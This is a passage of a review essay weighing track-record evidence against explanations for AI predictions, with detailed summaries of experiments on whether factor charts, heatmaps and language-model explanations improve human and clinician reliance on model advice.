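Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether trust in a medical prediction needs reasons. Those who would base trust on a track record can point to harm caused by plausible explanations in medicine. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this made it less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a large trial early because those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often.

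On this view, choosing a model that is easier to understand over a more accurate one leads to avoidable deaths. Durán and Jongsma, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, argue that information about a system's reliability can justify a doctor in accepting or overriding its output, even if she can't follow how the system produced it. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) also argue that trust should be based on performance. They see promise in Shapley values but do not accept explanations as a substitute for validation, and they ask researchers to report calibration and results for subgroups of patients.

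*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, replies to the charge of "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. An accurate tool helps nobody if doctors ignore it, so this preference is a reason to build understandable tools. But it doesn't make their predictions any more likely to be right.

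Hatherley and colleagues go further and defend even explanations that don't match the model's real process. They note that human experts often misdescribe how they reached a judgment, and we rely on them anyway. But we also know that a doctor has passed examinations and treated other patients, which is a kind of track record. Hatherley and colleagues partly accept this, since they would combine charts with information about who built the system, how the builders tried to avoid bias, and how reliable the system is. Of these, the reliability figures are what support the claim that the prediction is right. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2025) himself complains that the focus on explanation has led researchers to neglect justification, which overlaps with explanation but is not the same.

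The case for giving reasons is strongest when someone wants to contest a decision. A track record shows only how accurate a tool is on average. Someone who has been refused a loan can accept that the bank's tool is usually right and still suspect that it used the wrong income for her. If the chart lists the income the tool used, she can correct any error in it.

The chart must be faithful if it is to help someone get a decision changed. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who says he is rejecting a technical upgrade for lack of money, when his real worry is how it would affect his own job. Lack of money is a good justification, but finding the money won't change his decision. Similarly, the bank may still refuse an applicant who corrects the income shown on an unfaithful chart.

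A track record is also evidence only about the kind of case that produced it. Afroogh and colleagues describe models that learned the paths of orbiting bodies but failed to apply Newton's mechanics to new physics problems. Their record on orbits would have misled anyone who used them for other problems. Reasons for the predictions could have helped by showing that the models relied on rules of thumb.

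### How good is the track record of language models?

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test of leading models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. The models were overconfident and mostly did worse than they would have by predicting the base rate.

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on questions about public events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places.

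The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where both teams forecast the same new questions.

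Beating a market is harder. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench questions for which entrants receive the current market price. By August 2026, 442 entrants had done worse than they would have by copying that price, and none had reliably done better.

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models search the web and forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92 percent of matches, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right. The share of forecasts that mentioned the market ranged from 12 percent for one model to 100 percent for another. Models can make the same prediction while citing different evidence. When a pick was wrong, the models often reported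 no error in their reasoning. One reported an error in only 36 percent of such cases, and another in 86 percent. Some of the wrong picks may still have been reasonable, since favourites sometimes lose.

#### Does this record carry over to factor charts?

We can't assume this record applies to a tool like PRISM, because the best forecasting systems work differently. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, attributes much of their success to web searches, several forecasts per question and later corrections. In one live test, removing the search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. In an autumn 2025 tournament, winning bots called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others. PRISM also makes many calls, but it uses them to compare versions of a fixed list of factors and doesn't search for new information.

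One of the corrections, Platt scaling, replaces a forecast's log-odds L with a + bL, where a and b come from past forecasts and their outcomes. On Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, this improved the Brier score by 0.016. Every bar in a factor chart would also have to be multiplied by b for the chart to add up to the corrected estimate. If b were 0.8, the +1.64 for hypertension would become +1.31, although the model would treat hypertension exactly as before.

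Accuracy also depends on the type of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least as good as top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to other types. One type is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A doctor who asks how quitting smoking would change this patient's risk is also asking a conditional question.

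For the risks of individual people, the results from Nan and colleagues are more relevant than any forecasting tournament. PRISM ranked stroke patients fairly well, but its AUROC for loan default and return to hospital was only about 0.65. Newer models may do better, but these results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the stroke, income and loan tables were public for years before the tests and a model may have seen some of the records in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a similar reason to doubt many claims that AI matches superforecasters, which is that the model may already have known the outcomes of the events used to test it.

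## Do people decide better when they are shown the factors?

A factor chart can help a doctor catch a mistake only if she notices that something is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people notice such mistakes when they use conventional predictive models, which learn from past records or labelled examples. In these experiments, all participants judge similar cases with the model's help, and some also see which factors moved its prediction. The experiments are the closest evidence on charts of language-model predictions, because the displays are much the same. The results may be too favourable for tools like PRISM, because a language model's answers vary randomly, which adds another source of error to the bars in the chart.

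### Comparing with the prediction alone

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a stroke-prediction tool that includes a chart of factors, and the doctors become more accurate. The prediction alone could account for the whole improvement. To measure what the chart adds, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees only the prediction.

The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on the comparison group. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine articles. It measured effects in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the typical spread of accuracy within a group. People who saw predictions with explanations were 0.59 standard deviations more accurate than people who worked alone. They were only 0.07 standard deviations more accurate than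 people who saw predictions without explanations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the explanations may have added nothing.

Even a clear lead over the prediction-only group wouldn't prove that people had used the explanations to judge the predictions. For a yes-or-no question, a person's accuracy is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of predictions that are right, a is how often the person accepts a right prediction, and b is how often she accepts a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time, and people accept 85 percent of its right predictions and 50 percent of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 78 percent. If a chart just makes them more compliant and raises both acceptance rates by 5 points, their accuracy rises to 81 percent, although they are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. With a model that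 is right only 40 percent of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy from 64 to 63 percent.

This is a practical problem, because many early experiments used models that were much better than the participants. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected results from several of them:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model and explanations |
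|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutritional content | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In all three tasks, people would have done better by accepting every prediction, so an explanation that encouraged blind acceptance would have counted as a success.

### When people are as accurate as the model

Bansal and colleagues designed their own experiment to remove this advantage. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as an average participant, so that copying its answers would help little. They recruited 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions.

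For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the model's answer, according to LIME. The researchers found no automatic method that could explain the logic questions, so they wrote those explanations themselves, using a preparation book. Participants who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90 percent right, a score they couldn't reach by copying the model.

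The prediction-only group also saw how confident the model was. On the beer reviews, this group was right 89 percent of the time, better than the model and better than people working alone, who were right 82 percent of the time. The group that also saw highlighted words was right 88 percent of the time. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing the prediction and its confidence in any of the three tasks. For the reviews, a researcher also picked out convincing phrases by hand, and these didn't help significantly either.

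Although the averages were similar, people shown an explanation of the model's answer tended to be more accurate when the model was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they were less accurate when it was wrong. Both effects would occur if explanations made people more likely to follow the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about them, people who saw the explanation did 5 percent better than the prediction-only group. Most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy for people to spot on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the model less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. Participants received feedback after every review, but a doctor who predicts strokes years ahead does not get feedback that quickly.

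The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then followed these low-confidence predictions less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out which of these predictions were wrong.

A tool like PRISM already shows a form of confidence, because an estimate of 41 percent is visibly less certain than one of 2 percent. Its bars therefore have to add something beyond the probability, and the explanations in this experiment did not. When Schemmer and colleagues compared explained predictions with no help at all, they counted this experiment's confidence display as a kind of explanation, so some of their 0.59 comes from displays without any factors.

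*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) reported similar results with tables of personal data. It used records of criminal defendants and census data, which factor charts often describe, but its explanations were short rules instead of bars. Seeing the model's predictions tended to improve people's accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding the rules made a meaningful difference. People could tell to some extent when the model was wrong, about as well without the rules as with them. The model's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy.

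#### Counting changes of mind

Someone who gives a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice might have given the same answer without it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore recommend asking people for an answer both before and after the advice. This makes it possible to calculate two rates:

- Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, how often did she switch?
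- Among cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong, how often did she keep her answer?

A useful explanation raises at least one of these rates without lowering the other. An explanation that only makes people more compliant raises the switching rate but lowers the keeping rate.

In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that explanations based on features (another word for factors) improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included similar examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the predictions easier to understand. They also cite an earlier experiment in which feature-based explanations raised the switching rate and left the keeping rate about the same. The benefit was limited, because participants became better at accepting good advice but no better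 at resisting bad advice.

### How large is the average effect?

The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), compared explained predictions with predictions alone. It covers about 7,700 participants and 27 articles, three times as many articles as the 2022 meta-analysis. The effects are again in standard deviations.

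| Experiments | Effect of adding explanations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Feature attributions, the category that includes factor charts, have a small positive effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the beer-review experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points, so an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would raise accuracy by about 0.6 of a percentage point. The same effect would be a larger gain in a task where people's accuracy varied more.

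The last two rows give reason to doubt even this. Haag rated each experiment for weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the fact. The benefits were largest in the weakest experiments, and in the best ones the effect could easily be zero. Haag concludes that the true contribution of explanations is probably smaller than the overall average.

The analysis includes only tasks with right and wrong answers, such as choosing a category. It leaves out experiments in which people gave estimates on a continuous scale, such as a 30 percent risk. It also measures overall accuracy, which can rise because people have become more compliant.

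### Doctors who see SHAP charts

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a medical factor chart. Its participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. The clinicians received the model's advice in three formats: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. Each format came with six short patient descriptions. The clinicians decided before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

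The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Across all 63 clinicians, the average was about 0.5 for the result alone, 0.6 with the SHAP chart and 0.7 with the clinical explanation as well. Senior doctors changed most:

| | Result alone | With SHAP chart | With SHAP chart and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
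| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The clinicians' ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability rose in the same order. The SHAP chart raised the weight from 0.43 to 0.69 in emergency departments but only from 0.48 to 0.50 in surgical departments, where the differences between the three formats were not statistically significant.

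Is 0.7 better than 0.5? That depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the doctor. If their errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that gives the most accurate final answer is

best weight = D / (D + T)

where D is the doctor's average squared error and T is the tool's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and a chart that raises it to 0.7 makes the final answers worse. A weight of 0.7 is best only if the tool's average squared error is about 43 percent of the doctor's. The measures in this study would look the same in either case, because acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability can all rise whether the advice is good or bad. The experiment is good evidence that SHAP charts can increase reliance on a prediction, but it doesn't tell us whether the additional reliance was justified.

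Other experiments did not find an increase. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians each estimated the survival chances of 59 patients under time pressure, a task close to that of a stroke tool's users. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations did not significantly change professionals' satisfaction with a model, their trust in it or their understanding of its recommendations.

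Clinicians do tend to like attributions when researchers ask them. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) had 39 nurses and physicians compare three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate: attributions, rules, and descriptions of what would have changed the prediction. The clinicians reported that all three increased their trust and understanding, and attributions had the clearest effects. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize attributions.

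But the researchers in that study had altered the records of all five patients to make them look sicker. An expert confirmed that the patients looked high-risk, and the model rated them all as high-risk. The clinicians never saw a false alarm, so the study could not test whether attributions would have made them trust one. It also had no group that saw only the predictions.

People's ratings of an explanation may not even show how much it influences them. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. This limits what we can learn from studies such as *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), which assessed whether 30 clinicians understood SHAP values and considered them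 useful.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

To test whether explanations protect people from mistakes, researchers have to include some wrong recommendations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, for example, five experts scored possible antidepressants for each imaginary patient. The researchers then showed clinicians a recommendation for the best-scored drug, a recommendation for a poorly scored one, or no recommendation.

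University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment with biased models, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

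Each clinician assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

Without help, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

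| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did not fully restore the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw the biased models' predictions. Clinicians who also saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only the biased predictions, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered only about two-thirds of the loss.

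However, the study doesn't show that explanations are harmful. The group with heatmaps did slightly better with both kinds of model, which wouldn't be expected if heatmaps only made clinicians follow the model more. Taken at face value, the four figures imply that a tool without heatmaps would lower clinicians' accuracy if it were biased in more than about 20 percent of cases, and a tool with heatmaps would do so above about 33 percent. The differences are too uncertain to establish these thresholds, but they are compatible with a modest benefit from heatmaps.

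It is unclear whether a factor chart would have worked better than a heatmap. When a model relied on age, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, and the clinician had to realise that the model was using the bones to recognise old age. Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A bar labelled "age 82" would have been much easier to understand. But doctors expect age to matter in pneumonia, so a long bar for age might have looked reasonable. They would have had to recognise that the bar was too long, which is harder than recognising that age doesn't belong in the chart.

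#### Across studies of clinicians

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

Three studies in the review found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and two of these are among the five that found an improvement. In those two, explanations evidently helped more when the model was right than they hurt when it was wrong. That might not hold for a tool that makes more mistakes. In two other studies, though, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it, as they should.

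Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and only one followed clinicians' decisions over time. Participants who judge vignettes cannot harm a patient, so their answers may not express trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it. Jackson and colleagues also cite hospital trials of AI tools in which doctors rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgment, and patients' outcomes did not change. In such hospitals, under-reliance could be a bigger problem than over-reliance, and a chart that increased acceptance of a good tool would help.

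### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from experiments with maze-solving tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking the answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked, so following wrong advice is not unavoidable. An explanation should therefore help if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

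Suppose a model is wrong one time in five, a correct answer earns a person 50 cents, and checking the model's answer always leads to the correct one. Checking then earns the person an extra 10 cents on average, so it is worthwhile for anyone who would do it for less than that. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking adds only a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone will bother.

This account could explain many disappointing results. For the law school questions that Bansal and colleagues used, reading the explanation and comparing it with the question took about as much effort as answering the question. On this account, the explanation gave people no new reason to check the model's answer because it saved them no effort.

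Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, after a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 percent suggested an answer. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the highlighted path as without it. In the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the path, and their accuracy improved. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether the path crosses a wall is much faster.

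The format of the explanation also mattered. Participants who received the same path in words, as a long series of steps such as "left, up, right", accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw it highlighted, and did no better than people who received no explanation. Another version coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion.

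People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A final experiment measured the monetary value participants placed on explanations, which was higher when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance. But unlike most explanations, a highlighted path proves the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however it was produced. Vasconcelos and colleagues also designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible error. They distinguish their paths from SHAP explanations, which list the factors that contributed most to an output.

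### What a reader can check in a factor chart

Nobody can tell by looking at ten bars whether they lead to the right probability, the way they could check a path drawn through a maze. But a chart does make some errors in a prediction easy to find. If the stroke chart lists hypertension for a patient who doesn't have it, her doctor can see the mistake at a glance, although a plain list of the inputs would also show it.

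A chart has an advantage over such a list when the model gives weight to something that should not count, such as the patient's hospital room number. Both would include the room number, but only the chart would show that it had moved the estimate. As with the blue path, the reader can see that something is wrong without calculating anything. The problem with the negative bar for asthma in the pneumonia example is harder to see, because a doctor must first ask why asthma would lower the predicted risk.

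Errors are hardest to find when a relevant factor has the wrong weight. To judge whether hypertension should contribute +1.64 or +0.80, a doctor has to estimate its effect herself, which is at least as much work as judging the patient without the tool. If people check explanations only when checking takes less work than deciding unaided, she will probably accept the displayed weight or ignore it. Most of a stroke tool's wrong estimates may be of this kind, because doctors expect most of its ten factors.

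How much effort it takes to check a prediction depends partly on the user's knowledge. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations helped experts when the model was uncertain but did not help less experienced clinicians. Two other studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in general. In another study, however, the experts who considered the explanations useful performed worse.

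Higher stakes should make people more willing to check, as larger payments did in the maze experiment. A doctor has more at stake than a 50-cent payment, but she may have only a few minutes per patient. Willingness to check is also not enough when the explanation doesn't reveal the error. Bansal and colleagues paid participants extra for beating the model, and the explanations still didn't help them do it.

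A developer could make some checks easier by changing the chart to mark entries that conflict with the patient's record, or to show the published range for the effect of hypertension beside the model's bar. A bar of +1.64 next to a range of, say, 0.6 to 1.0 would stand out much as the blue path did. Testing such a design would require a separate experiment with a prediction-only group and some deliberately wrong estimates. Showing the range would also require measurements of the effect of hypertension in real patients, which the language model's bars can't supply.

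## Do explanations written by the language model help people more?

Chatbots normally give reasons for a prediction in words, without a chart. Words can express things that a bar chart can't, such as how two factors work together or which fact is missing. But a language model can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong prediction, and those reasons may not describe what the prediction depended on. Several recent experiments measured how such explanations affect people's decisions, mostly compared with showing the model's answer alone.

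### Predicting incomes and grades

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with the task most like a stroke tool's, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They gave GPT-4o table entries about real people and asked it to make predictions and explain them. In one task, it predicted whether someone in the US census earned more than $50,000. In the other, it predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a class, using factors such as weekly study time, earlier failures and the parents' education. GPT-4o was right for 72 to 76 percent of the census cases and 67 to 69 percent of the students, depending on the prompt.

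Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases from one of the tasks and could see the table entries and GPT-4o's prediction for each case. A quarter of them saw nothing else. The others also read an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. After each decision, participants learned the right answer.

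The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. But people who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw only the predictions. The increase was smaller for persuasive explanations and smallest for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

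If a model is right 70 percent of the time, people who follow it more often would normally become more accurate. Their accuracy would rise by 2 points if they accepted 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions. The gain disappears if acceptance rises enough more for wrong predictions than for right ones. For example, accuracy doesn't change if people accept 3 points more of the right predictions and 7 points more of the wrong ones.

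Marusich and colleagues found signs of this second pattern. When readers saw explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and in some groups it rose more. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. Only 80 readers saw each kind of explanation, so the experiment could easily have missed a 2-point gain in accuracy.

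Of the 80 people who saw predictions alone, 24 were more accurate than GPT-4o on the cases they saw, compared with 25 of those who saw neutral explanations and 18 and 19 of those who saw the two persuasive styles. These differences may be due to chance. Extremely persuasive explanations made people slower to decide, even though timing started only when the whole text was on the screen.

### Arguments for and against an answer

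The participants in that experiment could use their own knowledge of jobs and schools. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines what happens when people can't work out the answer themselves. Its participants were high school graduates, who saw answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

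Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw a different kind of explanation: the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments.

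| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People accepted the most wrong answers when they read only an argument in favour, and the fewest when they read arguments on both sides.

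The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By this measure, the group that saw only the answers did worst, although it accepted fewer wrong answers than the group with the one-sided argument. This is because false trust also depends on how many right answers people accept. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the group that saw only the answers would accept 60 right and 54 wrong ones, so 47 percent of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The group with the one-sided argument would accept 74 right and 58 wrong ones, so 44 percent would be wrong.

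The better measure depends on how people will use the tool. Someone who acts only on the answers she accepts, and loses little by rejecting the others, needs to know how many accepted answers are wrong. If a hospital relies on its doctors to catch the tool's mistakes, it needs to know how many they miss. False trust also depends on how accurate the model is. If 90 percent of the answers were right and acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust would fall to 9 percent without an explanation and 8 percent with the one-sided argument.

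Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support only part of this. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. Both they and the group who saw arguments for and against judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8 percent for people who saw only the answers. Palod and colleagues also report that only arguments for and against raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. In their table, the summary did both too, though by less.

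The advantage of the two-sided arguments may also be due to chance. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between 54 and 47 percent is about seven judgments. The standard error of this difference is about 7 points even if we treat the judgments as independent, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for it.

A larger experiment gives this format some support. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. All could discuss the questions with GPT-4, which had answered 75 percent correctly. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. These arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not improve accuracy overall. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a 2-point loss in accuracy on the questions it got right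 would cancel a 6-point gain on those it got wrong.

Arguments against an answer may also confuse people who already know that it is right. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve it. When people said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the model's answer correctly 80.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 61.5 percent of the time with arguments for and against. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, the same arguments raised their accuracy from 46.7 to 56.7 percent. These groups are even smaller than those in the table, but the difference is a reason to test such arguments separately on experts and beginners.

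#### Choosing the argument to suit the user

A tool can show different people different arguments. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose illnesses and members of the public to answer science questions. Participants made 30 decisions with an AI assistant and rated their trust in it after each one. The doctors' trust affected how they used the next piece of advice. They accepted 26 percent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

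Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant argue for its advice when a user's trust was low and against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, by up to 38 percent, and accuracy improved by up to 20 percent.

Most of these experiments used a simulated assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled, but the method also worked with a real language model. It would be harder to use in a clinic. Participants had to rate their trust in the assistant after every decision, and inferring trust from their behaviour was not accurate enough to replace these ratings. They also learned straight away whether the advice had been right, whereas a doctor predicting strokes would not.

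### Why did explanations help with logic questions?

In one experiment, explanations written by a language model produced a large gain. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task and got very different results.

The first task used visual puzzles in which people look for the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. For each puzzle, 27 students answered alone, saw a model's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could revise their own answer after each step.

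| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students were more accurate after seeing the prediction, but their confidence didn't rise. The explanation made them slightly more confident and didn't improve their accuracy. In half of the experiment the explanation was a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the other half it was a heatmap from a specialised image model. The table combines the two. Every student went through the same steps, so the effect of the prediction can be separated from that of the explanation. But no group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, and the extra look alone might have increased confidence.

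In a second experiment, 100 students each received only one kind of help. Students without help solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles. Those shown a prediction solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, and adding a text explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities for all the options made no significant difference. Students who read text explanations followed 84 percent of the right predictions but corrected only 16 percent of the wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities corrected 38 percent. These differences in correction rates fell just short of statistical significance.

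Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 provided the predictions and probabilities, and it answered six of the ten questions correctly. The students were in four groups of 20.

| What students saw with the prediction | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
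| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were much more accurate than the other groups. They also beat the 60 percent they would have scored by copying every prediction, so greater compliance can't explain the result. This is strong evidence that a language model's explanations can help people recognise its mistakes, although the students still left more than half of them uncorrected. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong predictions, which needs clarification because at least one of them may be a copying error.

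Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations suited the logic questions better because both consist of words. To use a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, people have to translate it back into shapes and positions. The experiments also used different models, and the explanations may have differed in quality, so we can't tell from the results which difference mattered.

Putting an explanation in words is evidently not enough to make it this helpful, because the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less. Cohen and colleagues took the experts' explanations from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where those explanations hadn't significantly improved accuracy either. Something else about ChatGPT-5's explanations must have made them more useful to these students, perhaps how clearly they set out each argument, since the students rated them as clearer than the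 experts'.

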